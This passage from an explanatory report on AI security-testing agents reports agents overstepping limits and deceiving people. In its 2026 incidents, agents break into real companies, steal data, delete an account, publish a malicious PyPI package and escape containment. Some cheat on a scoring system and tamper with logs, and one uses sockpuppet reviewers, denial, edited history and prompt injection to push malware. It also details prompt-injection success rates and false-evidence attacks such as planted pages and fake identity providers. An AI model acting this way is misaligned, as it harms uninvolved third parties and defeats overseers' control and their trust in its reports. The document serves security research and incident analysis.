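In other respects the competition favoured the attackers. They could see the preceding conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause. The organisers asked vendors to turn off their filters, and switched off extended reasoning for most models. But each attacker had only one turn with the agent and could not adapt during a run. A hostile website has more opportunities, because a testing agent keeps sending it new requests.

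Attacks that worked on one model also often worked on others. Dziemian and colleagues tested 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, and they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attacker who doesn't know which model a security firm uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the strongest one. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

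The competition also provides some evidence about data markers. Attacks that imitated the boundaries between parts of the context succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. This difference is small and may reflect which participants chose the tactic, but it is consistent with the result from CAI.

### One model, many success rates

The 0.5% is one of several published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5. Gray Swan also has a benchmark of especially strong attacks, and one such attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic tested the model in its browser agent with an automated attacker that combined many techniques known to work, and measured a success rate of 8.0% before it added safeguards.

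| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attacker's success |
|---|---|
| One attempt in the competition | 0.5% |
| One attack that had already worked on some model in the competition | 2.5% |
| One very strong attack from Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% |
| One attempt by Anthropic's automated attacker, browser agent without added safeguards | 8.0% |
| Ten very strong attacks | 33.6% |
| Competition scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% (13 of 37) |
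| 100 very strong attacks | 63% |

The low rates are averages over many weak attempts, while the high ones come from tests that gave the attacker better material or more chances. The lower rows are probably more relevant to an operator whose agent will read a hostile site. An agent that reads 100 pages may give the site's owner about 100 attempts, although it could become more suspicious after noticing one injection.

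Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. If each very strong attack had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rates are 33.6% and 63%, so some attacks must fail almost every time while others succeed fairly easily. CAISI saw the same pattern on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. Independent attempts at 57% would have made success practically certain. A few failed attempts at an attack therefore don't show that the agent is immune to it, and even many reveal little about other attacks.

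### Results from 2026

Later system cards, which are developers' reports on new models, show that the setting matters as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all attacks in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, an attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with added safeguards.

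Safeguards made a much larger difference for Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Attacks on its browser agent succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without them and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. Opus 4.5 had a lower rate without safeguards, 8.0%, but the tests were different, so the figures don't show that Opus 4.8 was weaker. Within the same set of tests, rates without safeguards fell from one generation to the next. Safeguards also vary in quality. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its first set reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

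The effect of extended reasoning is unclear. With safeguards on, switching it off reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to zero in all 129 test environments. In the competition's follow-up tests, however, 30% of the reused attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning on, compared with 35% with it off.

By the summer, some of the published rates were close to zero. In coding tasks, attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July, in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The July figures are no longer the newest, because Anthropic has since released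 two further generations, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers prompt injection as a separate topic in the November card.

Anthropic ran or commissioned most of these tests on its own models, and comparable figures from other developers are scarce. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. A good score on known attacks is weak evidence that a model is secure, because new attacks raised the success rate in CAISI's tests from 11% to 81%. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

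### Whether explicit injection still works

In June 2026, Pasquini and colleagues wrote that explicit injection was "mostly ineffective" against modern models and defences, because agents could reliably recognise it. They therefore turned to deceptive evidence.

The competition supports them if "mostly" refers to single attempts, since more than nine in ten failed even against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model. But it also suggests that a persistent attacker can often get through eventually, because at least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37. Pasquini and colleagues also tested newer models than the competition did. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was vulnerable to 16% of the competition's reused attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

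One of their models was Claude Opus 4.8. In published browser tests, the success rate of attacks on it ranged from zero, with safeguards on and extended reasoning off, to 31.5% without safeguards. Which rate applies to a testing agent depends on how the operator has built it. An agent that works mainly through a command line is closer to the coding tests, where adaptive attacks on this model succeeded about 2% of the time, while one that opens the target's pages in a browser is closer to the browser tests. If the operator connects the model to an open-source orchestrator, the agent may lack the safeguards that Anthropic built for its own browser agent, and its rate would then be nearer to 31.5%.

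An injection copied from a 2025 paper will therefore probably fail against a strong current model, but one developed for that model by a skilled attacker still has a fair chance over a long test. Even at 0.5% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once in 39% of tests. The clustering in the measured results suggests that the true figure is lower than 39%, though not zero. Filters and better training let fewer injections through, while a policy based on where data came from can block the resulting tool call without recognising the injection.

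## False evidence that misleads the agent without instructing it

An attacker who expects the agent to recognise an injected instruction can plant false evidence instead. Suppose the agent is testing an online shop, and an old settings page on the staging site falsely lists the payment provider's server as one of the shop's test machines. The agent adds the server to its list of targets and starts probing it. It is still following the operator's order to attack the shop's test machines, but the page has misled it about which machines those are.

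Even a perfect injection filter would let the settings page through. A stricter filter would not help much, because real sites contain many instructions for human readers, such as a note asking staff to use a new login address, and a tester needs to read them. To block the settings page, the filter would need accurate information about which machines the shop owns.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, describe the general problem. They treat an agent as a function *A* that turns a query *q* and an environment *e* into a response. The attacker applies a change τ to the environment so that

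*A*(*q*, τ(*e*)) ≠ *A*(*q*, *e*).

The query is the same on both sides, and the formula does not require the changed material to contain an instruction. Zhan and colleagues also point out that agents that defer to outside sources invent fewer answers, but that this deference makes them easier to mislead with false sources.

In one study, five agents judged factual claims using ten retrieved passages. Making one of the ten passages false raised the share of confident verdicts that were wrong from 7.9% to 40.2%. False passages in the neutral tone of a news agency misled the agents more than formal ones with citations. The rates mean little now because the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old. The finding about tone is still a bad sign for filters, because unremarkable text has the fewest features for them to detect.

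### The June 2026 audit

The strongest evidence that this works on testing agents comes from Pasquini and colleagues. Their attacker controls the target but has no other access, and knows nothing about the operator or the agent. They audited 12 open-source agents and measured how easily a target could manipulate ten of them, leaving out two they could not reproduce faithfully. They ran each of the ten once with each of six models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) against each of three decoy targets, for a total of 180 runs.

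Every run started with fresh containers and an instruction to carry out a full penetration test. The run ended when the agent declared the test finished, reached 70 turns or ran a file that the attacker had left on the target. Running the file created a marker on the agent's own file system, so nobody had to interpret a transcript to decide whether the attack had worked.

Code chosen by the attacker ran on the worker in 176 of 180 runs (97.8%). The agent had inspected the file and judged it harmless before running it. In the other four runs, three with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one with GPT-5.5, the model refused to start the test. Every agent that began the test therefore ran the file, although its instructions had warned that the environment was untrusted.

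Pasquini and colleagues built the three decoys and designed them to succeed. If they were a random sample of all possible decoys, three successes out of three would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%. This uncertainty matters less for an attack than for a defence, because an attacker needs only one decoy that works and can test it on the same models beforehand. The 97.8% result is good evidence that such decoys exist for the leading models of mid-2026, but it does not estimate how often false material on an ordinary target would mislead an agent.

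The ten agents also differed less than ten separate systems would, because Pasquini and colleagues copied each system's instructions and main tools into one shared framework. They checked the attacks by hand from start to finish, but the results may still miss differences in the original software. Running each combination only once matters less than it normally would, because the results hardly varied. A more serious gap is that they give no success rate for explicit injection on the same decoys. They say it mostly fails against current models, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the attacker gains by leaving the instruction out.

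The authors work at Cracken, which sells an AI platform for testing companies' defences and so has a commercial interest in a finding that free tools are unsafe. But the systems are public and the paper lists the exact versions, so other researchers can check the result.

### When agents notice a decoy

Claude Opus 4.8 ran the attacker's file in all 30 of its runs in the audit. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, found the same model much harder to fool. They planted fake secrets in web applications and asked the agent to submit the real one if it could get it. Opus 4.8 submitted no fakes in 80 runs. It had been instructed to distrust conveniently placed shortcuts and check them against the application's behaviour, which may explain part of the difference. The fake-secret task also favoured the model, because an agent can check a secret before submitting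 it but cannot undo the effects of running a file.

A similar warning helped ARTEX less. ARTEX is an open-source attack framework that Roh and colleagues ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and on 20 of those it had failed to exploit the application. When ARTEX became suspicious, it was usually because of an inconsistency. In one run, it noticed that a page returned the same secret for every request, even those that should have failed. But in five runs, it called one item a decoy in its final report and presented another planted secret as real.

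A larger study also found that models often choose traps they have recognised. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, summarises work by Prinos, Brush and Denton in which 21 models looked at file listings, web traffic and similar material and marked what they would attack. The models fell for the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human testers. When a model's reasoning identified a trap, the model still marked it for attack 73% of the time. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. Marking a line has no consequences in that setting, so the study probably overstates how often a working agent would carry out the attack.

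Specific warnings can greatly help an agent recognise decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a testing agent called Rouxii recognised known open-source decoys 97% of the time when its prompt listed clues to look for, and 19% without them. Such clues may not work on new decoys. Caution can also make a legitimate tester less effective. hrbrmstr cites an experiment by the company Tracebit in which telling an AI attacker that decoys might be present sharply reduced its success rate. A password that a developer exposed by mistake looks much like one that a defender planted, and an agent that avoids both will miss real flaws.

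Some decoys fail because the agent does not need them. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested a small model that found a real leaked key, used it and never touched the nearby decoys. In another experiment, a legitimate agent that already held the correct key used a planted one instead, and the defence cut off its access. These were single sessions with models of under 10 billion parameters, so they show that both outcomes can happen but not how often.

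### When the target hides a real flaw

An agent can avoid every decoy and still be wrong about what its own tests have shown. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ATOBench*, using Juice Shop, a deliberately flawed online shop that people use for practice. A relay passed every request from the agent to the shop unaltered, and the shop carried it out. In half of the runs, the relay changed certain replies before the agent read them.

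Each run with false replies was paired with a run that had the same model, instructions, tools and budget but true replies. There were 15 pairs for each combination of five models and three kinds of false evidence, which made 225 pairs, or 450 runs. A run counted as a proof only if its record contained direct evidence of the flaw, its final report stated the flaw, and the record supported the claims in the report.

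| Flaw in the shop | What the false replies showed | Proved with true replies | Proved with false replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database injection | Successful attacks looked like failures, every time | 44.0% | 0% |
| Password data inside a login token | The data was missing from one token | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| Access to another customer's basket | The basket looked like the agent's own, twice | 45.3% | 40.0% |

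With false replies, the agent proved the basket flaw in four fewer runs out of 75, a difference that could easily be chance. It proved the login token flaw in 19 fewer runs, and GPT-5.5 had the largest drop, at 53.3 percentage points. For database injection, all five models dropped to zero. In 22 pairs of runs, the agent proved the injection flaw with true replies and definitely encountered the false ones in the partner run. It failed to prove the flaw in the partner run in all 22 pairs, compared with 10 of 48 such pairs for the login token and 8 of 21 for the basket.

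Agents did much better when the false evidence was temporary. One more login produced a genuine token, and 44 of the 45 runs that found the password data reported it properly. With database injection, the relay disguised every successful attack that matched its rules. Chen and colleagues had confirmed that another form of request would get past those rules, but none of the 19 runs that tried a different approach recovered the proof. Doubling the time limit in a separate set of 18 pairs did not help.

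The zero reflects less badly on the agents than it seems to, since an agent that sees only failed attempts has no good reason to report a success. The agents' next actions are more worrying for safety. In the median pair, the run with false replies contained 14 more actions than its partner, nine of them repeats. The shop had carried out the original requests, so the agent was repeating attacks that had already worked. Repeating a login does little harm, but a false "failed" after an order or a deletion could lead the agent to make several real orders or deletions. If each extra call had a 1 in 100 chance of an unintended outside effect, 14 calls would have about a 13% chance of causing at least one.

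Chen and colleagues tested one practice application and one orchestrator, with a limit of 40 tool calls for two of the flaws and 70 for the third. They used false evidence only to hide real flaws. They did not test whether agents would believe in a flaw that didn't exist or mistake another company's server for part of the shop.

### Whose login page is it?

Mistakes about ownership are especially likely at login pages. Many sites use single sign-on, which redirects the visitor to an identity provider, a separate service that checks the password and sends the visitor back with a token proving who they are. The identity provider often has a different web address and may belong to another company. An agent that refuses to leave the staging site's address cannot log in, so it cannot test anything behind the login page.

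Vervier (2026), in *Oh Hai AI! Pwning AI Pentesters*, a talk at the TROOPERS security conference in June, argued that attackers can mention a fake identity provider somewhere the agent is likely to look, such as a support ticket, and wait for the agent to try its credentials on the fake provider. The attacker never communicates with the agent directly. The text need not contain any instruction to a model, and one of the slides is headed "This Is Not Prompt Injection".

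Vervier considers and rejects four remedies. A list of approved identity providers fails when a company runs its own. Checking where a redirect came from fails when the service is undocumented. Even with better instructions, the model cannot establish who owns a domain. Asking a person to confirm each login defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Vervier therefore presents the problem as a design flaw in these agents that no patch can fix.

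This is convincing for an agent that knows nothing about its target, but authorised tests usually start with more information. The shop knows which identity provider it uses and can name it before the test, just as AWS's customers list outside services that the agent may reach but not test. The talk's abstract (TROOPERS, 2026) allows for this by stating that prompt engineering cannot help "unless you know in advance what the target will look like". Large organisations that have lost track of their own login services are harder to handle, and they often most need a test. The agent could also ask a person about each new login address, which would interrupt most tests only a few times and seems a modest loss of autonomy.

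The slides give no success rates, so the argument shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Vervier also has a commercial interest as chief executive of one security company and a director of another that sells penetration tests. But the steps he recommends to companies take little effort and make sense whatever the size of the risk. He advises them to give the agent accounts that exist only for testing, change the passwords straight after the test, and check user-written content for planted references.

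Genuine identity providers raise the same scope problem as the payment provider. The agent is allowed to enter a password on the provider's login page but not to test the page for flaws. Because agents routinely test the login forms they find, an agent that treats this page as part of the shop will attack a company whose service thousands of other businesses may rely on.

### How a misled agent harms third parties

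None of these studies counted attacks on outside companies, so the size of the risk is unknown. The most direct danger is a false belief about who owns a machine, like the one the settings page creates. The agent's recorded reasoning then looks like competent work, because it shows a tester finding a document and following it up. An operator who checks the log won't find a planted instruction, though they might after an injection.

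An agent can attack a different machine from the one it was targeting even though the address has not changed. When the defence built by Roh and colleagues identified a client as an attacker, it sent that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. ARTEX's attacks succeeded on the copy in 61 of 120 tasks, while the real targets remained intact. The switch protected the owner and harmed nobody in this case, but it also means that an agent cannot rely on a familiar address and plausible replies to prove which machine is answering.

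If the agent gives a real employee's password to a fake identity provider, the attacker can use it wherever that employee has access, including at the shop's suppliers. Using a test-only account instead limits the damage to what that account can reach.

In the worst case, which Pasquini and colleagues produced, the attacker's code runs on the worker, so the attacker no longer needs to deceive the model. They could use the worker to attack arbitrary outside targets in all 12 systems, because any guardrails mostly checked the model's tool calls rather than the traffic itself. Vervier adds that the agent may be able to reach systems that the attacker cannot, for example because a company's firewall lets the security firm through.

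The consistency checks in ARTEX's better runs suggest that the agent would avoid some of these errors by reading more carefully. But someone who controls the whole target can keep its contents consistent, and then further probing will not reveal that the settings page is false. The operator has to establish who owns a server from a source that this person cannot alter, such as the contract or a phone call to the client.

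## The 2026 incidents in which test agents reached real systems

Between January and July 2026, AI agents taking part in security tests attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, have each confirmed at least one such incident. All five were measuring how well a model can hack, not running penetration tests for clients. They mostly used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a target machine.

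Unlike the test of the online shop, an evaluation of this kind has a fictional target, so there is no client to consult when something looks odd. Evaluators also tend to switch off some of the safeguards in released models to measure the most a model can do. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how an agent can harm third parties, but weak evidence of how often commercial tests do so.

### Anthropic's four incidents

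OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In September it reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. By then it had searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many from outside security testing, and found no other case as severe.

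Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers, built the environments for all four. Each prompt told the agent that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the agent could look for the flag, so the agents lacked the list of addresses that a human tester would start from. Each run involved a single agent and lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

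In July, Anthropic judged that the most serious damage occurred because a fictional company in a test had nearly the same name as a real business. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of the fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the user's name. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found the real business, whose web application was open to the internet. The agent made the same mistake in three other runs of the exercise.

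The agent downloaded the email addresses of the application's users, read their data and chat histories, and deleted a user's account. It deleted the account fewer than 100 actions after finding the company. The attack ended when the application's servers stopped responding. Anthropic's July report mentioned credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but not the deletion. The agent had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. The shared name misled the agent much as the false settings page would mislead the agent testing the shop, although nobody had planted the name.

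Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, had to break into a different fictional company. A document in the test environment contained instructions for the company's developers to install a package that did not exist. The agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an account to publish there, and it took more than 1,300 actions between its decision and the upload. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number to register with, and at one point tried to find money to pay for one.

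The package was online for about an hour before PyPI removed it, and 15 real systems installed and ran it in that time. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. This is plausible because few other people would install a package whose name had not existed the day before. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into the vendor's live database. The run timed out while the agent was preparing another package.

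The agent had no information that this vendor existed when it uploaded the package. The package reached and harmed the vendor through PyPI's ordinary service, much as an order replayed on the staging site can reach a payment provider.

In the third incident, an internal research model lost its target partway through the exercise because the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The agent searched for the machine, concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, and scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It mistook nearby machines owned by outsiders for the targets of other competitors in the exercise. The agent broke into one company's application with basic techniques, downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the system remotely.

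The agent stopped when it recognised a real company's name and decided that the company was out of scope. It had taken more than 450 actions since its first break-in. Even so, this was the only one of the four incidents that ended because the agent recognised its mistake.

The fourth incident, the oldest, dates from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The agent tried to end the run because it could no longer complete the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this. It tried seven more times. Between those attempts, it reached the internet and found a third party's machine, where a password left in a file gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to access, and read one person's private information. The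 run ended when the agent used up its token budget.

That agent got out by the same route as the internal research model. The three incidents reported in July all happened in April or later, so the route must have stayed open for at least two months.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the first three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. A third party may not notice that an agent has entered its systems, so an operator can infer very little from a lack of complaints.

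The first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In most of all the runs reviewed, the agent presumably had no working route to the internet. The rate therefore probably understates how often an agent with internet access attacks outsiders, which is a more useful figure for an operator.

### The AI Security Institute's open-internet test

AISI's test comes closer to answering that, because AISI gave its agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them.

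In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), between 25 and 28 July, an agent took action on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Chance would not easily produce the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol if the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belong to one sustained effort by Mythos 5, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often a new test would go wrong.

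In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, the agent seems to have wrongly treated the project as connected to its task. It researched the project's maintainers and proposed a code change. It then created a second account, posed as an independent programmer and vouched for the change. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names.

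A member of the public warned that the change contained malware. The agent denied this, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and considered starting again under a new identity. A maintainer rejected the change.

The agent also used prompt injection, normally a danger to the testing agent itself, against other people's software. It hid an instruction in a bug report, where a coding agent might read it and run the malicious code. In another message, meant for AI agents, it falsely presented the change as approved.

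AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect. For example, the person who suspected malware opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI acknowledges that worse outcomes were sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that people's vigilance prevented them, not a technical barrier. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved.

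The instructions were partly at fault. AISI had not told the agents to avoid acting against outsiders or deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards.

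Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. Their ability to do so is unsurprising, but in 112 of the 122 runs the agents had open internet access and took no unsanctioned action, so access cannot be the whole explanation. AISI is unsure when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

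In July, OpenAI's models left their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a difficult evaluation in which they must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a flag. Some of its tasks may have no known solution. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers on outside services. They shared findings through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. The incident was very different in scale from Anthropic's, where each agent worked alone.

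At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Before that, an agent had taken control of part of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents also compromised some research systems at OpenAI, their operator.

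Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were involved. Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July and connected them to the intrusion the next day.

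The victim published its own account, which broadly agrees with the operator's on what the agents took. Anthropic has not named the organisations its models broke into, so outsiders are much less able to check how badly those organisations were affected.

### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models, Muse Spark, had broken into another company. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in another post by Willison (2026), blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". The model then exploited a security flaw at the other company. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson who called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating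 and would publish a full retrospective.

Google's incidents happened earlier, in May, but became public later. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini models under test at Irregular got onto the open internet and broke into three companies. The exercise was apparently misconfigured, and the models reportedly did not retrieve any information. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found publicly exposed credentials in the others. Google said the affected organisations had been told and testing procedures had changed.

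Google learned of the break-ins only at the end of July and judged that it did not need to disclose them publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them in September after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs with no such lapse on record, as Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

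The dates suggest that public disclosure helps uncover other incidents. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Google heard about its incidents within days. Without OpenAI's announcement, the older break-ins might have stayed hidden for longer. The number of announcements that summer therefore partly reflects people starting to look for incidents, and does not mean that agents suddenly became more dangerous in July.

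During tests in Irregular's environments, Anthropic's models broke into four organisations, Google's into three and Meta's into one. Some of these may be the same organisation, because the developers may have used some of the same exercises. At the company it attacked, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. Weaknesses at one supplier, Irregular, affected three of the largest AI developers.

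### Official and independent investigations

The incident at OpenAI has had the most outside scrutiny. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI redacted parts of the report, but the investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

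Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheated answers, which included attempts to tamper with logs. The break-in at Hugging Face was part of a wider effort to cheat on a test. The investigators studied about 1,200 agents in six days and call their own work brief. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour, while the security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on its internal investigation.

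METR also agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended by mutual consent, and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI intends to have METR review its incident as well. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

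An independent check of Anthropic's incidents is useful partly because Anthropic has changed its assessment of them. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning failures in the model's own behaviour. It based that report heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

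A letter about the Meta incident from US Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) calls for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents. It describes "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access", which fits OpenAI's case much better than Meta's. According to Meta and Irregular, no model had to break out, because the network was already open. Stronger containment standards could address both problems, but only if somebody also checks that each environment is set up as intended.

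### Accidental access, intended access and escape

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also distinguishes configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the case of an OpenAI agent that reached the internet by its own efforts. Google's case belongs with the configuration errors. AISI's fits neither group, because AISI had opened the network on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses this difference between Anthropic's incidents and AISI's.

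How an agent got online matters a great deal to the operator, though it makes no difference to the company whose systems the agent reached. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI had intended its environment to be isolated, but the agents got out anyway. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

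The published accounts do not report that a hostile target caused any of these events, or that an outside attacker planted instructions or false documents to lure an agent out of its test. The closest parallel is that agents influenced one another, through the accounts and instructions left on GitHub in AISI's test and through the message board in OpenAI's. An injection filter that screened ordinary web pages would have caught little in most of these cases. They mostly resemble errors that an agent makes unaided, although inventing a reviewer to get malware approved is hard to describe as an error.

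| Incident | Instructions | Network access | Reported harm | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, four runs | Find a user's name; no internet access; no scope set | Open by accident | Theft of user data and deletion of an account at one company | Misconfiguration; a real company shared the target's name |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | Break into a fictional company; no internet access; no scope set | Open by accident | Malicious package ran on 15 systems; intrusion into one vendor's database | Misconfiguration; agent treated a real repository as part of the exercise |
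| Anthropic: internal model | Retrieve a flag; no internet access; no scope set | Open by accident | Intrusion into at least one company | Misconfiguration; target shut down during the run |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | Retrieve a flag; no internet access; no scope set | Open by accident | Takeover of a third party's machine; exposure of one person's information | Misconfiguration; agent broke its target and could not end the run |
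| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Solve a cyber range; no ban on acting against outsiders | Open on purpose | Attempts to deceive maintainers and spread malware; no resulting harm found | Unrestricted access; difficult and sometimes faulty tasks |
| OpenAI: internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Exploit a given piece of software | Meant to be closed; agents escaped | Theft of private data and credentials at Hugging Face; intrusion into a Modal customer's application | Agents looked outside the test for answers; containment failed |
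| Meta: Muse Spark | Unclear | Open by accident | Intrusion into one company | Misconfiguration at Irregular |
| Google: Gemini | Capture-the-flag exercise; details unclear | Open by accident | Intrusions into three companies; reportedly no information taken | Apparent misconfiguration at Irregular |

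## Why the agents continued outside their task

The agents could reach outside systems because the network was open, but that doesn't explain why they attacked those systems. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompts set no scope and included a false statement that the agents had no internet access. Some agents also had a task they could not finish, and the models may have been too inclined to continue. Because these causes occurred together, reading the transcripts can't show how much each one mattered. In September, Anthropic reported experiments that varied several of the causes separately. The experiments cover the three incidents it disclosed in July. Anthropic has only briefly examined the fourth, which involved the early version of Opus 4.6.

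### Re-running a transcript with different evidence

The main method is resampling. Researchers cut off the transcript at a chosen action, edit what the agent has just seen, and let the same model continue from there many times. If the continuation runs to several turns, another model makes up the replies of the outside systems, so the re-runs attack nobody. A grader, also a language model, records whether the agent still takes the harmful action. If *h* is the original transcript up to that point, *h*′ the edited version and *a* the action, the effect of the edit is

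*P*(*a* | *h*′) − *P*(*a* | *h*).

A large difference means the evidence influenced the decision. If the difference is close to zero, the agent would have done much the same either way, whatever reasons it gave. The main advantage of this comparison over asking a model why it acted is that it doesn't rely on the model's explanation, which may be mistaken or dishonest.

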